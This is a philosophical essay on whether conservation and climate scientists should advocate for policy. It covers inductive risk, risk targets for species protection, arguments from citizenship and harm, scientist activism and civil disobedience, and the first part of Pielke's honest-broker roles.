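The philosopher Mark Sagoff has disputed the empirical premise, arguing that many species are redundant because others can perform the same functions, and that in some ecosystems a few species perform most of them. Odenbaugh replies that this redundancy has limits. In the systems that two ecologists studied, more plant species improved resistance to drought only up to a point, so an ecosystem may lose some species without much effect and then suffer badly if the losses continue. Species that seem unimportant may also support the ones that perform these functions.

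Even if Odenbaugh wins that argument, his strategy has problems. Lackey's imaginary bird lives in one small region, and perhaps nobody's crops or drinking water depend on it. If so, a biologist who may appeal only to ecosystem services has no case for saving it. A biologist who wants to save the bird for its own sake but tells a committee only about pest control is also hiding her real reason. Chan warns that farmers and fishers asked to bear costs will suspect a hidden agenda unless biologists openly admit that they value biodiversity. Odenbaugh's advice therefore best suits biologists whose real concern is human welfare.

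### Ends and means

Noss is unusually open about his motives. Developers destroyed his favourite childhood places, which filled him with "sorrow and rage", and he vowed to learn about the plants and animals he loved so that he could help defend them. He thinks a conservation biologist can still be an objective scientist, because values and science mostly apply to different things. A goal such as saving species from extinction is "largely outside the bounds of science" and may come from an ethical position, a law or a policy, but scientists can study how to reach it. Once there is a goal, they must be as objective as they can when they design experiments and analyse data, and must give up cherished assumptions that prove untenable.

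Suppose a law requires an agency to keep a frog from going extinct. Biologists can test whether fencing its ponds works better than removing the trout that eat its tadpoles, and they may find that their favourite method fails. Noss would have them recommend the better method, and he calls this advocacy. Lackey would allow almost the same advice but call it policy analysis. They disagree much more about whether scientists should also defend the law's goal in public, as Noss wants them to. He writes that there is "no merit" to the position that the diversity of life is worthless.

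The division is useful, but arguments about means often turn out to be about ends. *The new conservation debate* (Miller, Minteer and Malan, 2010) examines a long dispute between conservationists who favour strictly protected parks and those who favour combining conservation with local development. It argues that the two sides disagree about what conservation is for, and that the focus on which approach works masks this. For example, critics faulted the Ranomafana National Park Project in Madagascar both for failing to stop people clearing forest in the park's buffer zone and because too little tourist revenue reached local people. Someone who cares only about lemurs could ignore the second failure, while someone who cares mainly about poverty might think it the worse one. Choosing a means can also be a moral choice, because governments have evicted people to create parks.

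Baumgaertner and Holthuijzen (2017) argue in *On nonepistemic values in conservation biology* that measuring nature can't be strictly separated from valuing it. In their view, central concepts such as biodiversity have both factual and evaluative parts, and conservation biologists should analyse the values along with their methods and results. This is plausible for the concepts, but whatever a biologist's reason for counting frog species, her count can still be right or wrong.

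### Inductive risk

None of this refutes the value-free ideal, because it only forbids biologists to let their values influence whether they accept a claim. The argument from *inductive risk* is an objection to that rule.

Scientists often have to accept or reject a claim without being certain, and either choice could be wrong. Inductive risk is the risk of such an error. If one error would do much more harm than the other, it seems reasonable to require less evidence before guarding against the more harmful one. But how much harm an error does depends partly on values.

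In an example with invented numbers, a biologist must decide whether to report that a frog is threatened. Mistakenly reporting that it is threatened does 1 unit of harm, because landowners give up income for nothing. Mistakenly reporting that it isn't threatened does 9 units of harm, because the decline is missed. Correct reports do no harm. Let *p* be the probability that the frog is threatened.

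- If she reports "threatened", the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1.
- If she reports "not threatened", the expected cost is *p* × 9.

The first cost is lower when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so above that probability the claim is worth making. If the two errors were equally costly, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Now suppose that her data give a probability of 0.3:

| | Expected cost of "threatened" | Expected cost of "not threatened" | Better report |
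| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed decline costs 9, false alarm costs 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Threatened |
| Each error costs 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Not threatened |

Two biologists could therefore have the same data, agree on the probability, make no mistakes and publish opposite reports.

Adopting a strict standard of proof involves a value judgement, even if it is called good science. A biologist who reports that a frog is threatened only when she is at least 95% sure acts as if a false alarm were nineteen times as bad as a missed decline. Someone might believe that, but it is as much a value judgement as believing that a missed decline is worse.

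### Why not just report the probability?

One might reply that the biologist should report the 0.3 and leave the decision to someone else. Lackey thinks decision-makers need facts and probabilities from scientists. In *Elemental Conservation Units*, Wood and Gross (2008) similarly separate the scientific task of assessing extinction risk from the normative task of choosing, and their subtitle describes a way to communicate the risk "without dictating targets for protection".

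This works very well in the frog example because the number 0.3, unlike the word "threatened", doesn't include a hidden judgement about costs. A legislator who worries more about landowners than the biologist does can use the same number and reach a different decision.

But the 0.3 itself depends on the biologist's choices. Suppose she has twenty years of records, and in one of those years a disease killed half the frogs. If her model allows for more epidemics, the probability that the frog is threatened is 0.3. If she treats the bad year as a fluke and leaves it out, the probability is 0.05. (These numbers are invented too.) She can learn very little from one epidemic in twenty years about how often the disease will return. If missing a decline is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and her choice of model determines which side of it the frog falls on. She may therefore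 reasonably want better grounds for leaving epidemics out than for putting them in. She will make many other choices of this kind, such as whether to count a doubtful sighting, and she can't refer them all to the legislature.

This objection is correct but easy to overstate. The biologist can report both probabilities and explain that the difference comes from the epidemic, which a legislator can understand. Most choices too small to mention won't matter, although many of them could add up if they all shift the estimate in the same direction. Reporting probabilities doesn't make the science value-free, but it leaves far more of the decision to other people than the label "threatened" alone does. The harm an error would do may affect how much evidence the biologist asks for, but it isn't evidence about frogs, so inductive risk doesn't entitle her to prefer the higher figure just because she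 wants the forest protected.

Sometimes scientists do have to give a yes-or-no answer. The US Endangered Species Act covers a species that is "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range". Offer-Westort, Feltz and colleagues argue in *What is an endangered species?* (2020) that "significant portion" expresses a judgement about acceptable risk. If scientists need values to apply such a phrase, someone has to decide whose values they should use. The philosopher Schroeder observes that this question has received less sustained attention than whether scientists need values at all.

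One answer is for scientists to use the public's values instead of their own. Offer-Westort and colleagues surveyed American adults in 2018 and got 909 usable responses. They told respondents that about 20% of the world's vertebrate species are thought to be threatened with extinction and asked what percentage would be acceptable. The median answer was 5%. The median respondent also said that federal law should protect a species once it has lost 10% of its historic range. The researchers conclude that the public tolerates less risk than policymakers and experts do, so scientists who adopted the public's values might call more species endangered.

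But the questions didn't mention what protection would cost, and people might answer differently if they had to pay for it. Values also vary among the public. People who identified as hunters, ranchers or defenders of gun or property rights accepted more loss, and people who knew more about the environment accepted less.

### How much is enough?

Judgements about acceptable risk matter most when scientists recommend how much to protect. Ecologists define a *minimum viable population* as the smallest number of individuals that gives a population a chosen probability of surviving for a chosen number of years. Wilhere (2008), who worked for Washington State's wildlife department, argues in *The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth* that science can't determine what either the probability or the number of years should be. He points out that no policy can guarantee survival, so deciding how much is enough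 means deciding how much risk society will accept.

The same is true of land. Scientists had concluded, for example, that 33% of Florida needed conservation, and that a population of grouse needed 250,000 hectares. Wilhere thinks that their analyses were objective but that their conclusions depended on targets they had chosen beforehand. Many scientists left this judgement unstated, but he praises Noss and his co-authors for admitting, in a 2002 study of the Yellowstone region, that they had picked targets they "felt comfortable with".

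The choice can be very expensive. Wilhere cites an estimate that raising the northern spotted owl's chance of surviving for 150 years from 90% to 91% would cost $1.4 billion. Raising it from 94% to 95% would cost $3.8 billion. Each extra percentage point buys the same reduction in risk, but the price goes up as the owl gets safer. Conservation biologists typically choose 90% or 95%, and sometimes 99%. In an informal experiment, nearly all of about 1,250 college students also chose 90% or 95%. Wilhere finds the agreement unremarkable, because neither group had to pay. (The same doubt applies to the survey of American adults.)

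Traill et al. (2010) reviewed decades of estimates and reported that a population needs thousands of individuals, not hundreds, to have "an acceptable probability" of surviving environmental fluctuations and catastrophes and continuing to evolve. They wrote that "the evidence is clear" and that conservation policy didn't reflect it. The evidence may well be clear about how the probability of survival depends on population size, but it can't show which probability is acceptable, so the finding includes a value judgement about risk. That may not matter much here. If every level of risk that people would seriously defend requires thousands of animals, they can disagree about values and still agree about the number. The value judgement matters when a different but reasonable choice of risk would change the answer, so scientists ought to check whether it would.

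Wilhere recommends roughly that. He wants scientists to calculate results for a range of targets, including ones that make conservation biologists uncomfortable, and to work with economists on what each would cost. If they use only one target, they should say that it represents one policy option among several. They may argue for the target they prefer, but not in the published assessment. He thinks scientists who don't take such precautions are guilty of a much more egregious kind of stealth advocacy than Lackey's loaded words. This seems right, because a word like "degraded" may incline a reader towards protecting a forest, whereas a target largely determines how many hectares to protect. In 2012 Wilhere named the unintended version "inadvertent advocacy".

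In the same year Noss and twelve co-authors came close to the opposite view in an editorial, *Bolder thinking for conservation* (reprinted as Noss, Dobson and colleagues, 2015). They wrote that experts' personal values are "impossible to escape" whether a target is ambitious or modest, although people often regard ambitious targets as value-laden and modest ones as objective. They thought the pro-growth norms of global society more often push conservation professionals towards timid targets than towards excessive ones. They called for protecting at least half of nature. Studies had suggested that a typical region needs between 25% and 75% of its area managed for conservation, and the editorial presented 50% as a scientifically defensible global target, slightly above the middle of the estimates to allow for uncertainty. This editorial provoked the reply from Wilhere and colleagues.

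Noss and colleagues are right that a modest target is no more neutral than an ambitious one. In 2010 governments agreed to protect 17% of the world's land, and that figure also reflects a view about how much nature it is acceptable to lose. But that doesn't make 50% an empirical finding. The studies start from goals such as keeping viable populations of native species, and choosing a figure on the high side of the estimates reflects the belief that protecting too little is worse than protecting too much. This is another judgement about inductive risk, and many people would share it. A conditional claim would be easier to defend: if people want a given chance of keeping a region's native species for a given time, they need to protect about this much land.

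### Is science therefore advocacy?

It is hard to maintain, after all this, that conservation scientists make no value judgements. Some people conclude that scientists are advocates whether they like it or not and may as well advocate openly. Nelson and Vucetich, who favour advocacy, think this is a bad argument for it. They set it out roughly as follows, and name Barry and Oelschlaeger among the people who make it:

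1. Science is inherently value-laden.
2. Advocacy is value-laden.
3. So science is a kind of unavoidable advocacy.
4. It is acceptable to do what is unavoidable.
5. So advocacy by scientists is acceptable.

Nelson and Vucetich accept the first two steps but deny that the third follows. By the same reasoning, they say, birds lay eggs, and birds and bats are both flying animals, so bats lay eggs. Two things can share a property without being the same kind of thing. (They call this error the fallacy of composition, though "undistributed middle" is the more usual name.) They grant that science may be advocacy for objective analysis and clear thinking, but this is different from advocacy for a policy.

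The fourth step doesn't help much either. Even if every paper contains a little advocacy, scientists could still have a duty to keep it small, just as a surveyor who can't avoid all measurement error still shouldn't add to it.

Odenbaugh also denies that the presence of values in biology is enough reason for biologists to advocate them. The values might be morally mistaken, or advocating them might do more harm to biology's public standing than the advocacy is worth. He does think biologists should advocate, but that conclusion depends on his argument about human welfare.

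A value judgement is closer to advocacy when it settles more of the policy. A biologist who reports that a frog species is threatened, because she thinks missed declines are worse than false alarms, has made a value judgement, but she hasn't said whether the government should buy its ponds, pay the landowners or do nothing. A scientist who builds a 95% chance of survival into her model and says that a third of the state needs protection has settled much more of the policy.

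Nelson and Vucetich don't always keep to their own distinction between values and advocacy. They reject the inference from one to the other, but their claim that supplying policy-related facts is a kind of advocacy looks very much like that inference. To support the claim, they would have to show that a scientist's choice of facts favours a particular policy, which is only sometimes true. Their main case for advocacy doesn't depend on this claim, because they argue from scientists' duties as citizens.

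## Do scientists have a duty to advocate?

Nelson and Vucetich think scientists have a duty to advocate. They collected the arguments for and against advocacy by environmental scientists, rewrote each one as premises and a conclusion, and found most of them defective, including some on their own side. They think two arguments survive, one from social harm and one from citizenship, but they regard only the citizenship argument as fully sound.

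### The case against advocacy

Every argument against advocacy that they found has the same general form:

1. A scientist has some obligation to serve society as a scientist.
2. Advocacy conflicts in some way with some aspect of science.
3. So scientists, or science as a whole, should not advocate.

People rarely state the first premise, but hardly anyone denies it. The second premise varies. Some say scientists who advocate lose their credibility, and others say advocacy goes against the nature of science. Nelson and Vucetich suspect that many scientists also have practical worries they seldom publish, such as losing research time or annoying the agency that funds them.

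Whichever conflict one chooses, it doesn't by itself show that scientists shouldn't advocate. Teaching also conflicts with research, because it takes up time, but scientists still teach. Nelson and Vucetich therefore add the missing premises that advocacy is valuable, that scientists have distinctive skills, and that those skills would be very useful in making policy. An opponent of advocacy must then claim that the harm from the conflict outweighs these benefits, and Nelson and Vucetich think nobody has shown that it does.

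They first refute the claim that advocacy *unavoidably* damages credibility by pointing to the biologists E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco, who all advocated effectively and kept their colleagues' respect. Against the weaker claim that advocacy *risks* damaging credibility, they argue that scientists grant one another scientific credibility, since only scientists can judge such things as whether a sample was large enough, and that they almost always grant it to honest work. They doubt that their own advocacy for a particular reading of the Endangered Species Act has made any colleague distrust Vucetich's technical paper on wolf predation. They think the chemist Linus Pauling lost credibility because his claims for vitamin C were unwarranted, not because he was an advocate.

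This is plausible about colleagues, but Lackey is worried about legislators and loggers. Nelson and Vucetich treat outsiders' distrust mainly as a loss of effectiveness, and say that anyone who refuses to trust a transparently honest scientist is to blame for doing so. That may be right, but blaming county commissioners doesn't help the salmon if they ignore an accurate forecast because they think its author is a campaigner.

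Advocacy can also be dangerous. Nelson and Vucetich mention blacklisting, and death threats over wolves, old-growth forests and feral cats. They answer that the risk of being harmed unjustly doesn't generally excuse anyone from doing the right thing, and that politicians accept similar risks. But politicians chose a job that includes those risks, and a graduate student who studies feral cats may not have. A duty that exposes her to threats needs a better justification than one that takes an afternoon.

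### Neutrality, uncertainty and expertise

Another objection is that scientists should be neutral. Nelson and Vucetich reply that whether someone may be neutral depends on the issue, not the person's profession. Anyone can be neutral about strawberry ice cream or whether the next US president will be a woman, but nobody should be neutral about child abuse or whether a woman is capable of being president. They argue that "neutrality about environmental abuse guarantees environmental abuse", just as neutrality about child abuse guarantees that people will abuse children.

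The comparison assumes an agreement that most environmental disputes lack. Almost everyone thinks child abuse is wrong, but farmers who irrigate from a dam have good reasons for wanting to keep it. Calling the dam "environmental abuse" assumes they are wrong, much as the word "degraded" does. Even people who agree that something is wrong can disagree about policy. Social workers who all abhor child abuse disagree about how readily the state should take children from their parents. Nelson and Vucetich concede that their view may be "too extreme". They then make a weaker claim, that scientists should at least discuss a policy that might be grossly wrong, which counts as advocacy under their definition. Lackey could accept this weaker claim without changing his position.

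Their example of a judge is better. A judge should be impartial about a particular ruling but not about justice. She can still rule, but if she is impartial, she would change the ruling if someone showed her that she had mishandled a point of justice. A scientist can likewise hold a policy position and be impartial, as long as she would give up the position if her analysis turned out to be faulty.

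Nelson and Vucetich distinguish uncertainty about a scientific claim from uncertainty about the value of a policy, in response to the objection that science demands strong evidence while policies nearly always rest on weaker evidence. A biologist who doesn't know whether a frog population is falling by 2% or 10% a year can still recommend digging a second pond now if it is cheap and worth digging in either case. Their own example is less convincing. They say the value of getting wealthy people and countries to emit less carbon is not uncertain, but governments argue mostly about how much less, and at whose expense.

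The last objection Nelson and Vucetich consider here is that scientists know too little about the other issues involved. An expert on salmon may know nothing about electricity prices. They answer that policy making is interdisciplinary, and that it would be unfair to ask the people who supplied many of the premises to leave before anyone draws a conclusion. Some park policies, for example, rely on the idea of "natural regulation". Ecologists are best equipped to say what regulation is and philosophers to say what "natural" means, so the policy needs both. This is a good argument for including the salmon expert in the discussion, but it doesn't give her overall verdict on the dam more authority than the irrigation engineer's.

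### The argument from social harm

Showing that the objections fail doesn't show that anyone has a duty, as Nelson and Vucetich acknowledge. One positive argument comes from cases like that of Sherwood Rowland, a chemist whose research had identified CFCs, a class of industrial gases, as a danger to the ozone layer. He campaigned against them before he knew for certain what ozone loss would do, because he thought the possible consequences too severe to wait and see. The argument runs:

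1. Failure to advocate could result in great social harm.
2. Every citizen ought to oppose great social harm by advocating as well as they can.
3. Scientists are citizens.
4. So scientists have an obligation to advocate against great social harm.

Nelson and Vucetich find this largely right but too narrow, since it covers only issues on which a scientist fears great harm. But the narrowness seems more like a strength, because most people already believe that someone who knows a bridge is unsafe must warn those about to cross it, even if they don't think citizens have a general duty to campaign.

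But the person at the bridge has a duty to warn, which is less than a duty to recommend a policy. In *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis* (2025), the political philosopher Thomas Fossen starts from the historian Naomi Oreskes's picture of the scientist as a sentinel, who must warn society of problems "about which ordinary people have no other way of knowing". Fossen finds this plausible, but notes that warning people of a threat isn't the same as determining what they should do about it, and that people can take a warning seriously and still decide to accept the risk. In Rowland's case the difference hardly mattered, because the obvious remedy for damage by CFCs was to stop releasing them. A biologist who warns that a dam will end a salmon run leaves officials several options. They could remove the dam, truck the fish around it, or accept the loss of the run.

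The first premise can also be used to argue against advocacy, because advocating the wrong policy could do great harm too. Nelson and Vucetich reply that future generations may blame scientists for refusing to advocate just as much as for advocating mistakenly. That's fair, but it means a scientist has to compare the two risks in each case and can't conclude that she must speak just because harm is possible.

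### The citizenship argument

Nelson and Vucetich's preferred argument drops the condition about great harm. Renumbered to run in a single sequence, it is:

1. A scientist has some obligation to serve society as a scientist.
2. Advocacy conflicts in some way with some aspect of science.
3. Advocacy, meaning the assessment, formulation and promotion of policy positions, is a valuable and intellectually challenging activity.
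4. Scientists have a moral obligation to be good citizens.
5. Because advocacy is valuable, being a good citizen morally requires advocating "to the best of their ability".
6. So citizen scientists have an obligation to advocate.
7. In practice, the considerations in 1 and 2 override this obligation on only a few occasions.
8. So scientists, as individuals, and science, as a whole, should advocate.

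They have conceded their opponents' two premises at the start and argue that the duty usually wins anyway.

The fifth premise is controversial, though Nelson and Vucetich call both it and the fourth uncontroversial. Coaching children's football and giving blood are also valuable, and a good citizen needn't do either to the best of her ability. More plausibly, citizens have a duty to contribute something and some freedom to choose what. A biologist who counts frogs carefully all week and volunteers at a hospice on Sundays doesn't seem like a bad citizen, even if she has never written to a legislator. Nelson and Vucetich allow that other duties, such as being a good parent, regularly come first, and that limited time and skill can justify doing less. These allowances make the premise easier to believe, but it then demands much less than "the best of their ability" suggests.

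The breadth of their definition causes another problem. If assessing a policy is advocacy, then the biologist who tells the legislature what will happen to Lackey's bird with and without the logging bill has advocated, and she may have done her duty. The argument can't establish that she must also urge legislators to pass the bill unless premise 5 is changed to require good citizens to *promote* policies. Nelson and Vucetich write that all citizens must actively promote what they are justified in thinking right, but this is far more controversial than a duty to help assess policies.

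They also ask whether anything about scientists could excuse them from advocacy. Lawyers, teachers and religious leaders are all special kinds of citizens, and we don't think their jobs excuse them. Judges in many countries, however, must keep out of party politics, even though their legal knowledge could make their contributions useful, because the losing side in a trial has to be able to trust them. Scientists may be more like teachers than like judges, but whether they are excused depends on how much the public needs a source that all sides trust. The answer may also vary among scientists, since a university ecologist who writes a newspaper column is in a different position from a government biologist whose assessment determines whether a species gets legal protection.

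The remaining premise, premise 7, is that conflicts with science rarely override the duty. This is close to the reverse of the premise that Nelson and Vucetich demanded from their opponents, who had to show that the drawbacks of advocacy outweigh its value. They criticise the other side for not meeting this burden, but they don't measure the drawbacks and benefits either. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, the psychologists Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) still describe the empirical basis for such comparisons as thin, at least for activism. Nelson and Vucetich suggest that when citizenship and science conflict, one should ask whether society most needs another technical paper or scientists' contributions to honest advocacy. But if Lackey is right, society might also lose a source of information that both loggers and environmentalists accept,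 which is worth more than one paper.

Premise 7 could be true of each scientist but not of the profession. One biologist's testimony in favour of a bill probably does nothing to public trust, but if every biologist testifies, legislators may start to treat biologists as a lobby. The step from individuals to "science, as a whole" has a similar weakness, because scientists will disagree about policy, as Nelson and Vucetich expect them to. A forester who is justified in thinking a logging ban wrong has the same duty to oppose it as a colleague who is justified in thinking it right has to support it, so it isn't clear what science as a whole should advocate.

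So the argument establishes less than its proponents claim. It makes a good case that being a scientist is not a good enough reason to ignore public affairs, and that "I only do research" is a poor excuse for staying silent when a biologist knows something a legislature badly needs to hear. Whether she should also recommend a policy depends on her job, the issue and how her audience will react.

### Plain citizens and philanthropists

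Scientists could fulfill a duty to advocate with less damage by advocating as citizens rather than as scientists. In a 2001 article that Nelson and Vucetich quote, L. A. Nielsen accepted that scientists have a responsibility to advocate, but said they should do so as plain citizens and leave their "special access and influence as professionals at home".

Nelson and Vucetich call the idea that scientists should promote policies without using their intellectual resources "pathologically disempowering". They compare it to telling philanthropists to support their causes without using their money. They think a scholar's intellectual advantage is no more unfair than a philanthropist's financial one.

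The comparison doesn't help them much, because many people do think the rich have too much influence on policy, and many countries limit political donations for that reason. It also misrepresents Nielsen, who asked scientists to give up their special access and influence, not their knowledge. A biologist can write to her newspaper that the owls are declining, give her evidence, and add that she thinks the forest is worth more than the sawmill. Readers can use her knowledge as they like. If she signs as a professor, the title properly supports her claim about the owls but may also lend weight to her view of the forest's worth, on which she is no more expert than her readers.

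Nelson and Vucetich warn that silencing scientists muffles "the voice of the most knowledgeable among us" and amplifies the voices of the ignorant. Their argument is persuasive for factual questions about owls, but less so for how to weigh protecting owls against protecting jobs.

Nielsen's rule would be hard to follow, though. In a small logging town everyone knows who the owl biologist is, and a reporter will call her a scientist even if she doesn't call herself one. She can't set aside the influence she has as a scientist, but she can say which of her claims it should apply to.

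### Is silence support for the status quo?

Supporters of advocacy often reply that staying out of politics isn't neutral either. Nelson and Vucetich argue that a scientist who refrains from advocacy typically gives implicit but strong support to whichever policy the most powerful people favour. They quote the conservation scientist Bern Shanks: "professionals are advocates, even when they remain silent". This claim covers scientists who say nothing, so it goes further than two points about what scientists do say: Shrader-Frechette's point that treating unequal positions as equal is biased, and the complaint by Noss and his co-authors that people mistake timid targets for objective ones.

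Silence can affect a policy without being support for it. If the only biologist who knows that a dam is killing salmon keeps quiet, the dam will probably stay. But everyone is silent about nearly every policy, and a salmon biologist who has never commented on bank regulation doesn't thereby support the current rules. Silence doesn't always favour the status quo, either. When a law already protects a forest, a biologist who says nothing during a campaign to repeal it helps the campaigners, if anyone.

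Lackey doesn't address the charge directly, but his position implies that scientists who inform a decision aren't staying silent. A scientist who tells a hearing that the salmon run will probably disappear if the dam stays could badly hurt the dam's owners, even if she doesn't say what she prefers.

This answers the charge well when officials want the information and take it seriously, but less well when they don't. Fossen argues that scholars who stay quiet, or restrict themselves to advocacy, signal that the division of labour between science and society is working and that they can live with the results. If a scientist calmly describes a catastrophe and goes back to her office, people may conclude that it isn't very serious. Lackey's scientist can correct them by saying how bad the consequences would be, but if they ignore her for thirty years, Lackey suggests little beyond continuing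 to tell them.

### From public leadership to breaking the law

Many of the stronger claims about duty come from people who think scientists have already tried that. In *Failure of science, death of nature* (2015), the Australian ecologist Harry Recher complains that scientists fail to "give moral direction" on how society uses the knowledge they generate. He thinks anyone with a publicly funded education or research grant should have to communicate with the community, and that universities should teach science students how. Much of this resembles Lackey's view that public funding creates an obligation to inform. But Recher also wants a smaller population and an economy that consumes less. Ecologists can estimate how a growing population will affect birds, but this gives them no special authority on how many children people should have.

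Boon (2018), in *Nature conservation in a brave new (post-truth) world*, also argues from failure. He thinks the usual objections to advocacy fall short given the world's unsustainable fisheries and scientists' failure to convince the wider public about climate change. These failures are a reason to try something else, but they don't show that more advocacy would have worked, and some climate scientists have been advocating in public for decades.

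The climate movement has taken the argument furthest. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* (Racimo et al., 2022) defines advocacy as taking a public stance, and activism as its more direct forms, such as petitioning and protesting. In civil resistance, one form of activism, people openly defy a law or order they think unjust and risk arrest.

In *Scientists must act on our own warnings to humanity* (2019), Gardner and Wordley argue that scientists have published, advised, voted, written letters and marched, and that none of it has worked on the necessary scale. They conclude that the scientists who raised the alarm have a "moral duty to join the popular movements demanding political action". Both are conservation scientists and members of Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement whose supporters had blockaded four sites in London for eleven days that April, leading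 to more than 1,100 arrests. They don't expect everyone to risk arrest, since the consequences would be much worse for some people than for others, and they suggest giving talks or helping to organise instead. *It's Time for Scientists to Rebel and Demand Climate Action*, an opinion piece from the same year, said more bluntly that "the time has come for scientists to break the law."

Gardner and Wordley's case depends on civil disobedience working. They cite research suggesting that sustained action by 3.5% of a population is enough to topple even a dictatorship. But cutting emissions takes decades of decisions by many governments, many of which voters can replace, whereas a dictator can fall in a week. Gardner and Wordley say it was too early to know how the London protests had affected policy, although Parliament had declared a climate emergency. Five years later, in *Actions speak louder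 than words*, Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024) still believed that protest and civil disobedience might be the most effective approach, but admitted that "we lack much of an evidence base" about what works and where.

They also answer the complaint that lawbreaking bypasses the proper channels by arguing that those channels favour fossil fuel companies, which spent over $125 million lobbying US politicians in 2018. The unfairness is real, but other groups can make the same argument. Farmers who think city environmentalists have captured their government have also blocked roads. A scientist who thinks her blockade is justified and theirs isn't has to argue that her cause is better, and voters disagree about that.

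Wyatt and colleagues describe a protest in April 2022 at which scientists glued enlarged title pages of scientific papers to the windows of the British government department responsible for fossil fuel policy. Police arrested nine of them, and the action made the front page of a national newspaper. In one survey of scientists that the article cites, 29% of respondents said they had engaged in climate advocacy, 23% had joined legal protests and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience. (Scientists who protest may also be keener to answer surveys about it.)

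Scientists who protest can be punished by their employers and professional societies. In December 2022 Rose Abramoff and Peter Kalmus interrupted an American Geophysical Union conference with a banner that read "Out of the lab & into the streets". Abramoff's employer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fired her, saying that she had misused government resources on a work trip. The union imposed sanctions on both scientists, but reversed them after thousands of scientists wrote in support.

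By 2025 the idea had reached the science-advice establishment. Tracey Elliott, a former British civil servant, argued for "responsible science activism" in *From publications to public actions* (2025), written for the UK's Foundation for Science and Technology. She sees activism as a supplement to ordinary scientific advice, wants institutions to protect scientists who take it up, and suggests, "arguably and provocatively", that failing to speak out makes the science community "complicit in climate denialism". The last claim is too strong, because a researcher who spends her career publishing evidence that the climate is warming is not helping anyone to deny it.

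Fossen gives a more careful defence. He thinks academics may protest *as* academics, in lab coats, even if they study something unrelated to climate, such as Mesopotamian clay tablets. They would be acting as members of a community whose warnings have been obstructed by vested interests, without claiming to know which climate policy is best. Because science can't determine policy, he wants them to demand a serious response to the findings but be restrained about pressing for very specific measures. He doesn't think all academics have a duty to become activists, and he says his argument doesn't automatically extend to other causes, such as nuclear proliferation.

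He has to show that societies haven't simply heard the warnings and decided to accept the risk. His evidence is that governments promised in the 2015 Paris Agreement to keep warming well below 2°C, then didn't do what this required. Lobbying may explain much of that. But voters can also sincerely support a target and reject the fuel tax that would help meet it. This inconsistency is common in democracies, and it isn't always because someone has obstructed a warning.

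### Does activism threaten impartial research?

In 2024 Ulf Büntgen, a geography professor at Cambridge, objected to the growing number of climate scientists who become activists. According to the student newspaper Varsity, he argued that scholars shouldn't have vested interests in the outcomes of their studies. He also warned that activists who "pretend to be scientists" could "diminish academic credibility" for the whole field.

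Several replies followed. Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024), in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, wrote that activism doesn't inherently bias science, and that value-free science is neither attainable nor desirable. Anguelovski and colleagues (2025), in *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism*, complained that Büntgen hadn't defined "science" or "activism". RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, argued that people who dislike a scientist's advocacy often attack her for advocating at all, so that they don't have to say which of her values they reject. Some critics surely do this, and one test is whether they would object equally to a scientist who campaigned for their own side. If they would, the charge of bad faith fails and the worry about bias still needs an answer.

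Activism doesn't *inherently* bias research, but this point is limited because few people think it always does. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen has a better version of the objection, which Fossen discusses. Psychologists have found that belonging to a political group makes people more prone to biased reasoning. Van der Vossen concludes that academics who study political issues have a duty to avoid political involvement altogether, even as private citizens, though other considerations can outweigh this duty. Nelson and Vucetich conclude almost the opposite.

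Fossen replies that academics who avoid politics are biased too, that scholars can guard against bias, and that the need to get warnings heard may justify some extra risk of it. These are good reasons to reject a blanket ban, but the risk of bias remains. Suppose a researcher has gone to jail for a cause and then finds that the threat is half as bad as she said. Publishing the result will disappoint her friends and please the people she was protesting against. She may publish it anyway, but she will probably check it harder than a result that went the other way.

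Scientists often see both sides. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* (2025), a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, found that the case against advocacy rested on two basic worries, that it could bias science and that scientists could abuse their authority. The case for advocacy rested on a duty to inform and warn the public and a responsibility to defend science. Individual scientists could hold several of these views at once.

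The risk of bias depends on whether researchers advocate on the subject they study. Fossen's scholar of clay tablets can block a road in a climate protest without risking bias in any climate research. A climate scientist who does the same can explain the cause much better, but her activism could bias her later analysis of climate data.

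## What does an honest broker do?

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke argues that scientists have more choices than recommending a policy or supplying facts and staying out of it, the only two that most people in the dispute so far consider. He describes four roles for scientists who deal with policy and thinks a democracy needs people in all of them. He objects only to a fifth, in which a scientist promotes a policy while pretending to do something else.

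### Two questions, four roles

Pielke gets the roles from two questions, one about democracy and one about science. A critical review of the book in American Scientist (2008) explains both.

The first question is how democracy works. In the view Pielke names after the US president James Madison, politics is a contest between interest groups, and an expert who wants to affect the outcome joins one like anybody else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, the public can only choose among the alternatives someone puts before it, so experts help by making those alternatives clear. *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* (Grundmann, 2016) quotes a passage from the book that compares the public to a car owner, who doesn't tell the mechanic what the options are for fixing the car.

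The second question is how science relates to decisions. On the "linear model", people have to agree on the facts before they can agree on a policy, and sometimes the facts compel one. On the "stakeholder model", science for policy isn't value-free, and the needs of the people who will use it should influence what scientists study. Combining the answers gives four roles:

| | Linear model | Stakeholder model |
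| --- | --- | --- |
| Madison: groups compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: the public chooses among options | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The roles are more useful than the axes. A biologist doesn't need to know Schattschneider's work to answer a committee's factual questions, and the reviewer in American Scientist thinks the whole scheme is too simple. Pielke calls the roles ideal types that real behaviour only approximates. Pannell, an economist at the University of Western Australia, looked back on his work with policy makers and found that he had played all four, mostly without noticing when he switched. So it's better to identify the role a scientist is playing on a given occasion than to assign her a permanent one.

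### Where should the visitor eat?

The book's first chapter, Pielke's *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, explains the roles using the example of a visitor who asks you, a local, where to have dinner.

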